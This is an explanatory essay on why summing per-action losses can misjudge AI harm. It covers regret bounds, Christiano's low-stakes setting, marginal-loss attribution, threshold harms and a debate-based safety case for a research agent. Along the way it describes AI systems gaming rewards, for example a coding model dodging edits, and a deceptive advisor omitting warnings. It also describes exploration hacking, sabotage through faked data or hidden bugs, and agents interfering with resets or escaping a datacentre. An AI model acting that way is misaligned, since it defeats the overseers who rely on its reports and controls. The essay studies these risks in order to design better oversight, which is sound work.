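# Non-additive and compounding harms: when adding up small losses misjudges the damage an AI system does

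## Regret, low-stakes settings and the loss from a single action

Harm is non-additive when several errors together do more or less damage than the sum of what each would have done alone. It compounds when one error makes later errors more likely or more harmful. Some arguments for the safety of an AI system treat harm as a sum of small, bounded losses, one for each action the system takes, and conclude that frequent retraining keeps the total small. These arguments use mathematics from online learning, a branch of machine learning theory with roots in 1950s game theory. Whether their conclusion holds for real AI systems depends on what the theory assumes about losses and how much of the damage from each action the sum includes.

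### Online learning and regret

Developers usually train a model on a fixed dataset, test it on separate data and then deploy it unchanged. In online learning, training and use alternate. The algorithm receives an input, makes a decision, observes the resulting loss, and updates before the next input arrives. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) gives the example of a spam filter, whose inputs come partly from people trying to defeat it.

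No algorithm can promise a low total loss against such a source, since the source may make every available decision costly. Theorists therefore measure regret, the gap between what a learner achieved over a period and what a chosen standard of comparison would have achieved. The usual standard is the best single decision, held fixed throughout, that someone could have picked with hindsight. If the learner makes decisions x₁, …, x_T and faces loss functions ℓ₁, …, ℓ_T, then

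Regret(T) = [ℓ₁(x₁) + … + ℓ_T(x_T)] − min over x of [ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓ_T(x)].

A guessing game from Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, shows how a learner can keep its regret low. In each round an adversary hides a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. The player always guesses the average of the numbers so far. That average can move only a little in later rounds, and Orabona proves that the regret over T rounds never exceeds 4 + 4 ln T. Over a million rounds, the regret is therefore at most about 59, whatever the adversary does.

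Most problems are harder than this one, and regret typically grows as √T. The standard result is for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped. A straight line between two points on the graph of a convex loss never dips below the graph, so going downhill always leads towards the best decision. Online gradient descent uses this by moving the decision a small step after each round, in the direction that would have lowered the loss just suffered. Let D be the width of the set of possible decisions, G the steepest slope of any loss and η the step size. The proof in Hazan's book shows that, for a fixed step size, twice the regret is at most D²/η + ηG²T. The first term is large when the decision moves too slowly, and the second is large when it overreacts to each round. Setting η = D/(G√T) balances the two and gives a regret of at most DG√T. Hazan also shows that no algorithm can improve on the √T rate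 in the worst case, because when losses are drawn at random, some fixed decision will always turn out better by luck, and nobody can know beforehand which one.

Dividing total regret by T gives an average regret proportional to 1/√T. Ignoring constants, 10,000 decisions bring a total regret of 100 units and an average of 0.01, while a million decisions bring 1,000 units and an average of 0.001. Theorists call such an algorithm "no-regret" because its average regret goes to zero, even though the total keeps growing.

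The theory also requires losses to have an upper limit. Hazan points out that without one, an adversary could make the first loss so large compared with later ones that the learner never recovers.

### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used this theory to isolate an easier part of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. His proposal relies on online training, in which the system keeps training during use on the decisions it actually faces. An overseer, the person, group or process that judges the AI's actions, supplies the training signal. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do much damage before developers retrain the system. This is a demanding condition because it requires, for instance, that all the AI systems in the world together could not quickly corrupt the training process or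 seize resources from people.

Formally, suppose the system makes T decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at decision t and is aligned at every later decision. The stakes bound ρ is the largest difference in U_t that any single decision can make. The latency k is the number of decisions the system makes before training on earlier ones takes effect. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O(·) means "up to a constant factor".

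If we ignore the constant and set ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 1,000,000 decisions, the permitted shortfall is 1 × 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 units. That averages 0.01 unit per decision, when each decision could have lost a whole unit. With a hundred times as many decisions, the total rises to 100,000 units and the average falls to 0.001. The guarantee gives no protection in short deployments, because over the first 100 decisions it permits a shortfall of 100 units, the most that could be lost. Christiano therefore noted that the bound is meaningful only when ρk, roughly the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

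For convex losses, the bound in Christiano's formula grows faster with k than it needs to. According to Orabona, when feedback arrives after a constant delay of τ rounds, the optimal regret is of order √(τT), so a delay of 10 gives about 3,162 units instead of 10,000. The difference matters because a system can make many decisions in a few hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on the reactions of live users and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle takes in billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions. If one cycle contained 100,000 decisions, Christiano's formula would give no useful bound until the system had made ten billion decisions, whereas the √(τT) formula would start to give one after 100,000.

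The definition of U_t also implies that the loss from a single action is its full marginal loss, which is the expected difference the action makes, given everything already done and assuming good behaviour afterwards. The local loss is narrower, since it is the harm of the action judged by itself, without its effect on the losses from later actions. Suppose a coding agent adds a faulty date function to a library that many programs share. A reviewer who looks only at that change might put the damage at ten minutes of repair work, which is the local loss. The full marginal loss includes every invoice that carries the wrong date because of the function, even if nobody makes another mistake. Christiano's ρ has to bound the full marginal loss, because full marginal losses sum exactly to the total shortfall, whereas local losses need not.

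### Why retraining is supposed to absorb change

A model trained once and then left alone may fail when its inputs change, a problem known as distributional shift. Online training is supposed to make the change harmless. When unfamiliar inputs arrive, the system behaves badly for a while, but the overseer judges its decisions, developers train on them, and the system adapts. Each bad decision adds at most ρ to the loss, so the total loss during the adjustment is small, and nobody has to foresee the difficult inputs. Hazan's theorem supports this reasoning within limits, since it holds even if the next loss function is completely different from all the earlier ones.

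However, regret compares the learner with a fixed decision. If the world changes so much that no single rule does well throughout, a learner can have low regret against the best fixed rule and still perform poorly. Christiano wanted a comparison with an aligned counterpart of the model at each moment, and expected similar methods to provide one. He thought that a comparison with the most competent aligned model at the end of training would also be enough.

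A larger difficulty is that retraining moves a model towards whatever the training signal rewards. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Without intervention, the model would have edited code much less often. Staff noticed the habit through monitoring and rewrote the reward. Fast retraining on the original reward had produced the problem, so more of it would not have helped.

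Christiano's argument assumes a perfect training signal, which he acknowledged nobody can compute, since the best decision may depend on facts that come to light only years later. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imperfect signal changes the regret bound. The paper, led by the UK AI Security Institute, outlines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a given use) for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, after which developers reset the datacentre. The regret bound becomes O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the fraction of decisions that the system still gets wrong after successful training.

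The added error term grows in proportion to T. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and an error rate of 1%, the two terms are equal at a million decisions, at 10,000 units each. At a hundred million decisions, the √T term is 100,000 units and the error term is 1,000,000. As the deployment continues, the average loss levels off near 0.01 per decision. Over long periods, the total loss depends more on the quality of oversight than on the speed of retraining.

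### Convex proofs and neural networks

The √T guarantee has a proof for convex losses, but a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights, so moving downhill may lead to a local minimum far from the best solution. Christiano conceded this and offered a heuristic argument in place of a proof. Failure to find the best weights should hold back aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. In any case, a satisfactory alignment method must come with an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. Christiano added that the experiments he knew of in 2021 were broadly consistent with the theory.

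Later mathematics gives this argument only partial support. Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence*, explain that simple gradient methods generally cannot achieve sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than T) for arbitrary nonconvex losses. They recover the √T rate for losses that become convex after a change of variables, provided that the change meets a certain geometric condition. They also construct a case that violates the condition, in which gradient descent has regret proportional to T. *Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks* (2026) also warns against expecting sublinear regret when losses are nonconvex and the environment keeps changing, conditions an AI system in long use would face.

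Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, come closest to a proof for neural networks. They show that the losses are nearly convex in an extremely wide network, whose weights barely move during training. The bound for their control application has a √T term and a second term that grows in proportion to T but shrinks with the sixth root of the width, so halving that second term takes a network 64 times as wide. The required widths are also impractically large. They grow with at least the 24th power of the number of separate examples the network must be able to fit, so ten examples require a width of around 10²⁴ before constants.

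The obstacle seems to be computation more than information. An exercise in Orabona's textbook is to prove that a randomised algorithm can achieve sublinear regret on bounded nonconvex losses if its running time is unlimited. This fits Christiano's choice to compare a system with the best model that training can find. But the √T rate is still a conjecture for the kind of networks that companies deploy.

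### Harm in small pieces

Christiano recognized that low-stakes settings can still be unsafe. If a world had so many safeguards that any big change to infrastructure or government had to happen in small steps over thousands of days, every decision in it would be low-stakes. But if people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, Christiano wrote, the situation can still deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces". Buhl and colleagues similarly worry that checking their research agent's finished papers for false claims might miss "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors".

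Whether small harms amount to a large one depends on how they combine. Harm is additive when the joint harm of several errors equals the sum of the harms each would do alone, as when a clerk pays two mistaken refunds to two different customers. Harm is subadditive when the joint harm is less than that sum, as when two errors delete the same file and only one file is lost.

Harm is superadditive when faults together cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. Suppose a company releases a model only if it passes two safety tests. A fault in one test does no harm while the other works, but faults in both let a dangerous model through. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a danger of this kind, in which undetected errors in research results, or in how people combine those results, lead people to deploy a misaligned AI.

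Path dependence and lock-in are two further complications that arise over time. A process is path-dependent if its result depends on the order or outcome of its early steps. For example, an office that happens to choose one file format first will write all its later tools for that format. Lock-in is a state that is very hard or impossible to leave, even once people see that it is bad. The office is locked in if it discovers that the format loses data but cannot afford to convert twenty years of records.

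Suppose that an AI agent makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong, and that each error causes one unit of harm when it occurs alone. If harm is additive, the 100 errors cause 100 units, which is the ρε′T term from above with ρ = 1. If all 100 errors delete the same file, they cause one unit in total, although the error rate and the harm each error would cause alone are unchanged.

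## When summing losses is exact, and what the sum leaves out

Summing the losses from single actions gives the correct total even when harm is non-additive, provided each term is the action's full marginal loss. If 100 errors delete the same file, the first has a marginal loss of one unit and the other 99 have none, so the sum equals the true harm of one unit. Christiano's argument for low-stakes settings depends on this fact, which has a short proof.

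### Christiano's telescoping sum

Let y_t be the system's output at decision t, and y*_t the output an aligned counterpart would have chosen. As before, we define U_t(y) given everything that happened before decision t and assuming aligned behaviour after it.

At the first decision, U_1(y*_1) is the expected utility of a run that is aligned throughout. At the last decision, U_T(y_T) is the utility of the actual run, because no decisions follow. The total shortfall is therefore U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T).

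The next step links each decision to the one after it. U_t(y_t) describes a run with the system's actual outputs up to decision t and aligned outputs from then on. U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) describes the same run, so the two are equal. With three decisions, the sum of the full marginal losses is

[U_1(y*_1) − U_1(y_1)] + [U_2(y*_2) − U_2(y_2)] + [U_3(y*_3) − U_3(y_3)].

The sum telescopes, meaning that the second term in each bracket cancels the first term in the next, which leaves U_1(y*_1) − U_3(y_3), the total shortfall. Suppose an aligned run would be worth 100 units, the first decision lowers the expected value to 97, the second leaves it there, and the third lowers it to 90. The losses are 3, 0 and 7, which add up to the shortfall of 10. If chance events between decisions also move the expected value up or down, the identity holds on average but not in every run.

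The derivation does not assume that harms add up; utility may depend on the whole history in any way. Christiano treats each full marginal loss as the loss for one round of online learning, and the √T theorem applies if the losses are convex and ρ limits their size. The theorem allows each round's loss to depend on earlier mistakes, although it measures regret only along the learner's own path. Non-additive harm therefore does not make the sum wrong, but it can still defeat the argument if one of the marginal losses is very large, or if the overseer measures something other than the full marginal loss.

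### The performance difference lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, has an older version of the same identity. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what researchers now call the performance difference lemma. It compares two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The advantage A_π(s, a) is the gain from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, compared with following π from the start. If π is the system's policy and π* the aligned one, then over H decisions

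V(π) − V(π*) = the sum over all H decisions of E_π[A_π*(s, a)],

where V is total expected reward and E_π is an average over the states and actions that π produces. Each advantage, with its sign reversed, is a full marginal loss in Christiano's sense.

*Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) proves the lemma by inserting a hybrid policy that follows π for one step and π* afterwards. The difference in value between the hybrid and π* is the first advantage. The difference between π and the hybrid is the original problem starting one step later, so repeating the argument produces the whole sum. Rewards in this framework add up across steps, but a state can include a record of past errors, so the reward for a later step can depend on any combination of them.

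### Two errors that are harmless alone

Suppose an AI agent writes both of the company's safety tests. One faulty test causes no loss, but two cause a loss of 10 units.

The agent writes a faulty first test. An aligned agent would then write a sound second test, so the full marginal loss is 0. The agent instead writes a faulty second test. Because the first is already faulty, the full marginal loss of this decision is 10. The sum is 0 + 10, which matches the shortfall, and ρ is at least 10. A developer who introduced each fault separately into an otherwise sound system would measure a loss of 0 both times and might conclude that ρ is 0.

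The lemma holds for any two policies, so we can also swap them. We then follow the aligned agent's path and calculate how much each of its decisions gains over the faulty agent's, assuming faulty behaviour afterwards. The total is still 10 units, but all of it is now attributed to the first decision instead of the second, because one sound test is enough to stop the release.

Cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group produces together, has a general account of this freedom. Airiau, in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, notes that if players join a group one at a time and each is paid the amount by which they change its value, the payments always sum to the group's total. The sum telescopes as before, but each player's payment depends on the order in which they join.

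The Shapley value removes that dependence by averaging over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In the two-test case, each fault comes second in half of the orders, so each receives half of 10. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, give the theorem that this is the only way to divide the full total that treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to players who never contribute, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two games. Their course has an example with two partners who earn 1 and 2 alone and 4 together. If we read the partners as errors and their earnings as harms, the Shapley value assigns the errors 1.5 and 2.5, which splits the extra unit of harm equally.

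| Rule | First faulty test | Second faulty test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when the fault occurs alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal loss in order of occurrence | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harm avoided by repairing only this fault | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 10 |

*Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes on Christiano's argument, considers a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, none of them harmful without the rest, and asks whether the setting is low-stakes. By Christiano's definition, it is not if the system can meet all 100. An aligned system would leave the last precondition unmet, so the entire loss comes from the hundredth step. If nobody knows how many preconditions there are, however, each step already carries some expected loss. The notes suggest counting each precondition as harmful in itself. That might help an overseer intervene early, but dividing the harm equally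 would make ρ look 100 times smaller without making the last step any less dangerous.

### Which rule suits a training signal

Splitting the harm equally can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a careless job on either test saves 6 units of work. The best outcome is one careless job and one careful one, for a net gain of 6. If the agent is careless on both, it saves 12 but causes 10 in harm, for a net gain of 2.

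If the agent's penalty for each job is the marginal loss, counted in order, the first careless job adds no loss and saves 6. The second would save 6 but add a loss of 10, so the agent does it carefully and reaches the best outcome. If the penalties are Shapley shares instead, a second careless job saves 6 and adds a penalty of only 5 at that decision, so training favours carelessness both times.

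*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) shows that, for groups of cooperating agents, the Shapley value is not "performance-incentivizing", which means roughly that it does not reliably reward an agent for improving the joint result. The paper also shows that the Banzhaf index, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over all possible groups of the others, can over-blame agents. Suppose that any two faults among three tests cause 10 units of harm, a third adds none, and all three tests are faulty. Each fault adds 10 units in two of the four possible combinations of the others, so the index assigns 5 to each fault and 15 in total, although the actual harm is 10. The paper's own alternative avoids these problems but under-blames agents.

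Marginal charging seems the best of these rules for training, but it treats the first faulty test as harmless, which is true only if the agent behaves well afterwards. If the real agent will write a faulty second test one time in five, the first fault has an expected harm of 2 units. Christiano's sum includes those 2 units but assigns them to the second decision, so training doesn't encourage the agent to preserve a spare safeguard while its second decision is still unreliable. The policy gradient methods that Kakade and Langford analyse value each action by the system's own likely behaviour afterwards, so they would count the 2 units at the first decision. Charges of that kind can add up to more than the total harm, which makes them poor for accounting, but for training it mainly matters that each decision is adjusted in the right direction.

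### Overseers who score local loss

An overseer often sees one action with little of its history. A reviewer who reads only the second test, and does not know that the first is faulty, may record a local loss of 0. The recorded losses then sum to 0 even though the shortfall is 10. Local scoring can also overstate harm, for example if a reviewer records one lost unit for each of the 100 deletions of the same file.

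Training on local loss does not rule out deliberate harm. *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a deceptive AI that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI systematically leaves out problems the researchers have overlooked. When many answers are acceptable, a system can pick the ones that serve an aim spanning many queries and still earn a high reward on each query.

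One commenter objected that this is ordinary underperformance. If the overseer compared an answer that included the warning with one that omitted it, the first would score higher, as long as the overseer could recognise the problem. The objection is right for many single omissions, and it suggests a remedy, since comparing alternatives brings an overseer closer to the full marginal loss. But a reply pointed to cases where the damage takes several steps to set up and the overseer cannot take all the previous actions into account. Comparing options for the second test would not help a reviewer who knew nothing about the first test.

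The question put to the overseer also matters. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, two AI systems debating the research agent's work may argue over whether an answer is true or whether an action is the best next step. The first question concerns local loss, since a true statement can still mislead in combination with others. The second is closer to U_t, because whether an action is right depends on what came before and what will follow, but it is also much harder to judge.

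### A stakes bound that holds in every state

Even a perfect overseer cannot make ρ small, because ρ has to cover every state the system reaches, including those created by its own errors. Suppose an agent maintains a codebase in which each pair of faults interacts and causes 10 units of loss. The first fault adds no loss, the second adds 10 units, the third adds 20, and so on. With an error rate of 1% and no repairs, 1,000 decisions produce about 10 faults, which cause 450 units of loss, 90 of them from the last fault. After 10,000 decisions there are about 100 faults, which cause 49,500 units of loss, 990 of them from the last fault.

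The average loss per decision has risen from 0.45 to 4.95, although the error rate is unchanged. In the bound O(ρk√T + ρε′T), the average loss levels off only if ρ stays fixed, but here ρ grows with the number of faults. Retraining changes the model but leaves the old faults in the codebase.

A theorem by Kakade and Langford shows how far tests of isolated errors can mislead. If another policy π′ chooses the action in a random fraction α of a policy π's decisions, performance changes, to a first approximation, by α times the effect of isolated replacements along π's normal path. The theorem guarantees at least this change minus a penalty, which grows as α² for small α. The penalty depends on ε, the largest average advantage or disadvantage of π′'s actions in any state, including states that π alone would never reach.

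If π is the aligned policy and π′ supplies the errors, α is the error rate. Suppose isolated errors have no effect on average, but some state exists in which an error can lose everything of value. With a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of about 100 decisions, the loss can reach 99.5% of the maximum possible value at an error rate of 1%, and 1.8% at an error rate of 0.1%. These are worst cases, and most real systems should do better. But no number of tests along the normal path could rule them out, because the dangerous state lies off that path.

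Developers can try to keep such states out of reach. Buhl and colleagues reset their research agent's datacentre after every run, and they count errors instead of estimating the harm from each one. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome. They assume the worst about every error and try to show that the agent cannot make Z errors in one run. An agent that takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1% makes about one error per run, well below the limit if Z is 10. Over 100 runs it makes about 100 errors, so the argument fails if errors from different runs can combine. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the agent might interfere with the reset or coordinate across runs without communicating, since every run uses the same underlying system.

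### Consequences that appear years later

An overseer who sees the whole history still cannot calculate U_t if the results of a decision appear years later. Christiano replied that the system need only do as well as an aligned model in subjective expectation, meaning by the best estimate available at the time, rather than in every possible future.

This reply works well for ignorance that everyone shares. Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 design choices. At each one, a quick design actually has a 5% chance of causing 10 units of damage in five years' time, and a safer design means an extra loss of 0.3 units now. If all the available evidence suggests a risk of 1%, the quick design appears to have an expected loss of only 0.1 units, and an aligned agent would choose it too. People still suffer the damage, which is 500 units in expectation, but it isn't a failure of alignment because the shortfall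 against an aligned agent is zero.

The reply is weaker when the system knows more than the overseer. Suppose the agent's knowledge implies the correct 5%, while the overseer still believes 1%. An aligned agent would pick the safer design, which has an expected loss of 0.3 units, compared with 0.5 for the quick one. The overseer would favour the quick design, because the 1% estimate puts its expected loss at only 0.1. Training therefore pushes the agent towards the design it has reason to think is worse. Over 1,000 choices, this adds an expected 200 units of loss, while the overseer calculates a saving of 200.

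If the overseer uses an estimate Û_t in place of U_t, the sum may not telescope exactly, because the overseer can learn something between decisions that makes Û_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) differ from Û_t(y_t). The estimated shortfall for the whole run is then the sum of the recorded losses plus the sum of these revisions, with downward revisions counted as positive. Unbiased estimates produce revisions that average zero. If the overseer consistently underrates one kind of damage, the revisions are mostly downward, and the extra loss isn't recorded against any decision.

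Christiano's reply therefore requires an overseer who is at least as well informed as the system. He defined this condition in *Towards formalizing universality*. One set of beliefs dominates another, from an observer's point of view, if the observer would trust the first set on every question even after learning what both sets predict. In the design example, an overseer whose beliefs dominated the agent's would have absorbed the agent's evidence and would also estimate 5%. Christiano argued that it is enough for people to expect the overseer to be better informed. In his view, we worry about AI safety because we expect something bad to happen, so a method succeeds if it removes the grounds for that expectation.

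That argument is a reasonable standard for deciding what to do, but it does not put a limit on actual harm. Christiano noted that someone who searches through many computations may find one that tricks the overseer. Training is a search for outputs that score well, so the expectation of safety has to cover the whole search. The result also depends on whose beliefs set the standard. In his example, Google's engineers may believe that their AI serves a user's interests reasonably well, and the user may disagree. Christiano did not think any of the methods he listed, including debate, would plausibly meet the definition without an additional mechanism.

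Buhl and colleagues, whose safety case builds on debate, expect random errors in human judgement to average out during training but worry about systematic ones. They limit their agent to research questions that involve no value judgements, where they expect less bias, but still think getting good human judgements will be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

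## Thresholds that turn many harmless errors into one large loss

Even an unbiased overseer can misjudge an AI system if each error is too small to notice, or if errors do no damage until there are enough of them. Philosophers have studied both problems for decades, mostly through thought experiments about torture.

### The harmless torturers and the self-torturer

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each seem to do nothing wrong. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* describes a version in which each torturer turns up the dial on one victim's electric shock machine by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the pain at the top setting is excruciating. Each torturer can argue that the victim would have suffered just as much without that one turn.

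Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. Nefsky objects that this leaves open which acts belong to the set. If a turn of the dial made no difference to the pain, it is unclear why that turn should count among the acts that caused the pain.

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes the problem as it arises for a single person. In the case, as quoted in *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015), this person wears a device that causes pain and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each increase seems to earn him $10,000 without adding pain. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and would return all of it to be rid of the pain.

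An AI agent is in a similar position because it also makes a long series of choices. An overseer who compares only neighbouring settings will see the gain from each step but not the harm, so training on those judgements would reward the agent for going all the way to 1,000. White discusses a proposal by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman that a whole pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. White prefers to assess each choice against a plan that would have been reasonable at the start, whether or not the person adopted one. An overseer who followed this advice would need to know how far the agent had already gone.

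### Whether every step can be harmless

Both cases assume that no single step makes anyone worse off. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that this is impossible. The victim says he is not in pain at setting 0 and says he is at setting 1,000. If every setting felt the same as the one before, his answer would never change, so at least one step must feel different. The difference may be hard to find by comparing neighbouring settings. Settings 66 and 67 might seem identical side by side, even though 66 feels the same as no current and 67 does not.

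Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that a threshold must exist, because the leading theories of vagueness imply one, but denies that anyone must be able to perceive it. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids the question of perception by comparing two lotteries. The first sets the machine to a random level from 0 to 999, and the second sets it one level higher than the first would have. If no single step does harm, the second lottery is no worse than the first, whatever the draw. But both give the same chances of levels 1 to 999, and the only difference is that the second replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no current with a 1 in 1,000 chance of agony. The second lottery is therefore clearly worse, so at least one step must do harm.

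Most of the steps could still be harmless. Elga's argument rules out a thousand harmless steps that end in agony, but it allows 999 harmless steps and one terrible one. Nefsky points out in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that a real change in a cause of harm need not change the harm. One more car journey might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making any flood worse.

### Losses that an overseer records as zero

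Suppose an agent makes 500 changes to a website, and each adds 2 milliseconds to the loading time. Reviewers compare each version with the one before and cannot detect a difference of less than 50 milliseconds. They record no loss from any change and an error rate of zero, although pages now take a second longer to load. If they had compared each version with the original, as Kagan's example of settings 66 and 67 suggests, they would have noticed the slowdown after 25 changes.

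Small differences may also appear only as changes in frequency. Kagan imagines a victim who reports mild discomfort 11% of the time at one setting and 10% of the time at the setting below. An investigator would need about 15,000 reports at each setting to tell the two apart by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take only about 200 at each setting. An overseer who checks every small step may therefore need far more data than one who waits and checks the accumulated change, but waiting allows more harm to build up.

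In the website example, harm is additive, and the total is wrong only because reviewers round every term down to zero. When harm has a threshold, a careful investigator can record zero for every error without any rounding. Suppose 30 errors are enough to cause a disaster and an agent makes 200. Removing any one error would still leave 199, so an investigator who asks whether the disaster would have been prevented without that error will answer "no" for all 200. Christiano's sum avoids this mistake by taking the errors in order.

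### Expected harm and average harm

Kagan handles thresholds by counting each act's small chance of causing a large harm. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. If customers buy 67 chickens in a day, no single purchase makes a difference, since 66 sales would have led to the same order. But a customer who does not know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance that it will be an exact multiple of 25. If it is, one fewer purchase would have spared 25 chickens. So the expected effect of each purchase is one chicken, the same as the average effect. Kagan argues that the size of the crate does not matter, because a larger crate reduces the chance and increases the effect in the same proportion.

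Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that expected and average effects can differ greatly. His example is a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to add one shirt to expected production, the chance of exactly 18,000 other sales would have to be 1 in 5,000. Given his sales history, the real chance is far smaller, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

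Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that spare stock of this kind moves a threshold but does not remove it. Expected harm falls towards zero only for someone who has good evidence about where the threshold is and how many other people will act. Knowing only that a supply chain contains some spare stock gives little evidence of either. Hedden accepts that no argument can show in advance that expected harm equals average harm in every case. Kagan himself allows an exception for a customer who somehow learns that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day.

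Nefsky raises a different objection, about blame. If expected harm makes it wrong for someone with a very wasteful lifestyle to take a pleasure drive, it also makes it wrong for someone who hardly ever drives to take a hiking trip with the same emissions. This may be a good reason not to base personal obligations on expected harm alone, but it does not make the estimate of harm any less accurate.

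Kagan and Budolfson disagree largely about what people know, and Hedden seems right that what people know decides most cases. Developers who cannot say where a threshold lies should treat each error as causing roughly its average share of the harm. To claim that an error causes less than that, they need evidence about both the threshold and the number of errors.

### A threshold at an unknown number of errors

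Suppose a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm will happen once an agent has made a certain number of errors, and that this number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1,000. The first error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering the disaster, so its expected harm is 1 unit, as Kagan's averaging implies.

After n errors without a disaster, only 1,000 − n possibilities remain, and the expected harm of the next error is 1,000/(1,000 − n) units. That is 2 units after 500 errors, 10 after 900 and 100 after 990. A developer who counts every error as 1 unit of harm is right on average before any errors occur, but after 900 harmless errors that estimate is only a tenth of the expected harm of the next one. The developer may also take those 900 errors as a sign that the system is robust, even though the next error is ten times as dangerous as the first.

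This depends on knowing that the threshold is no higher than 1,000. Suppose instead that nobody knows its rough size, and that the chance that it is exactly k errors is proportional to 1/k, for k up to a million. Then the first error has an expected harm of about 69 units, and the 901st only about 0.16, because 900 errors without the large loss are strong evidence that the threshold is high. A run of harmless errors can therefore make the next error more or less dangerous, depending on what else developers know about the threshold.

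### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues try to supply the kind of evidence Hedden asks for by arguing that their offline research agent will make too few errors in any run to reach a threshold. Each run replaces one or two weeks of human work. A second copy of the system, which cannot run code, answers developers' questions and needs a separate safety case.

The argument rests on four claims:

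1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game so well that neither side could do much better with another strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Online training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

In the version of debate that Buhl and colleagues favour, one AI system supports an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and another assigns a probability to each. Human judges, or a model that imitates them, assess the smallest claims, and the result determines the reward. The method can fail if an agent avoids high-reward strategies, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and don't yet know how to rule it out. Debaters might also win with a false argument whose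 flaw neither side has the computing power to find. A newer debate protocol may prevent this, but it requires conclusions that do not change when the probabilities shift slightly. Buhl and colleagues do not believe anyone can make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques.

The fourth claim holds if Z, the fewest bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, is larger than the number the agent can take in one run. Buhl and colleagues consider three dangers: false research, malicious code hidden in the agent's output, and the agent's escape from the datacentre. They work through only the first, where bad actions might include faking data, designing a misleading experiment or leaving a bug in a paper's code. To make sabotage harder, they propose training a "checker" version of the model to debate each finished paper several times, and using the paper only if it passes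 every time.

The safety case sensibly assumes the worst about the remaining errors, because an agent might save its bad actions for cases that human judges cannot assess. Counting errors up to Z can give a much tighter limit on the loss than the regret bound does. Suppose the earlier agent, which makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong, works in ten runs of 1,000 decisions. If Z is 30 and a run that reaches it loses 1,000 units, the 30th error in a run can lose all 1,000, so ρ is 1,000 and the ρε′T part of the bound alone is 100,000 units. But if errors in different runs cannot combine, 100 errors can bring at most three runs to 30, so the total loss is at most 3,000 units.

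Z depends on what counts as one action, which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question. Thirty bad actions might amount to a single faulty program if each line of code is an action, but they would be a long campaign of sabotage if each action is a whole experiment. Developers therefore have to measure Z and the error rate in the same units.

### Clustered errors

Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that the agent stays below Z by calculating the expected number of bad actions from a probability distribution over the error rate. The shape of that distribution matters at least as much as its average.

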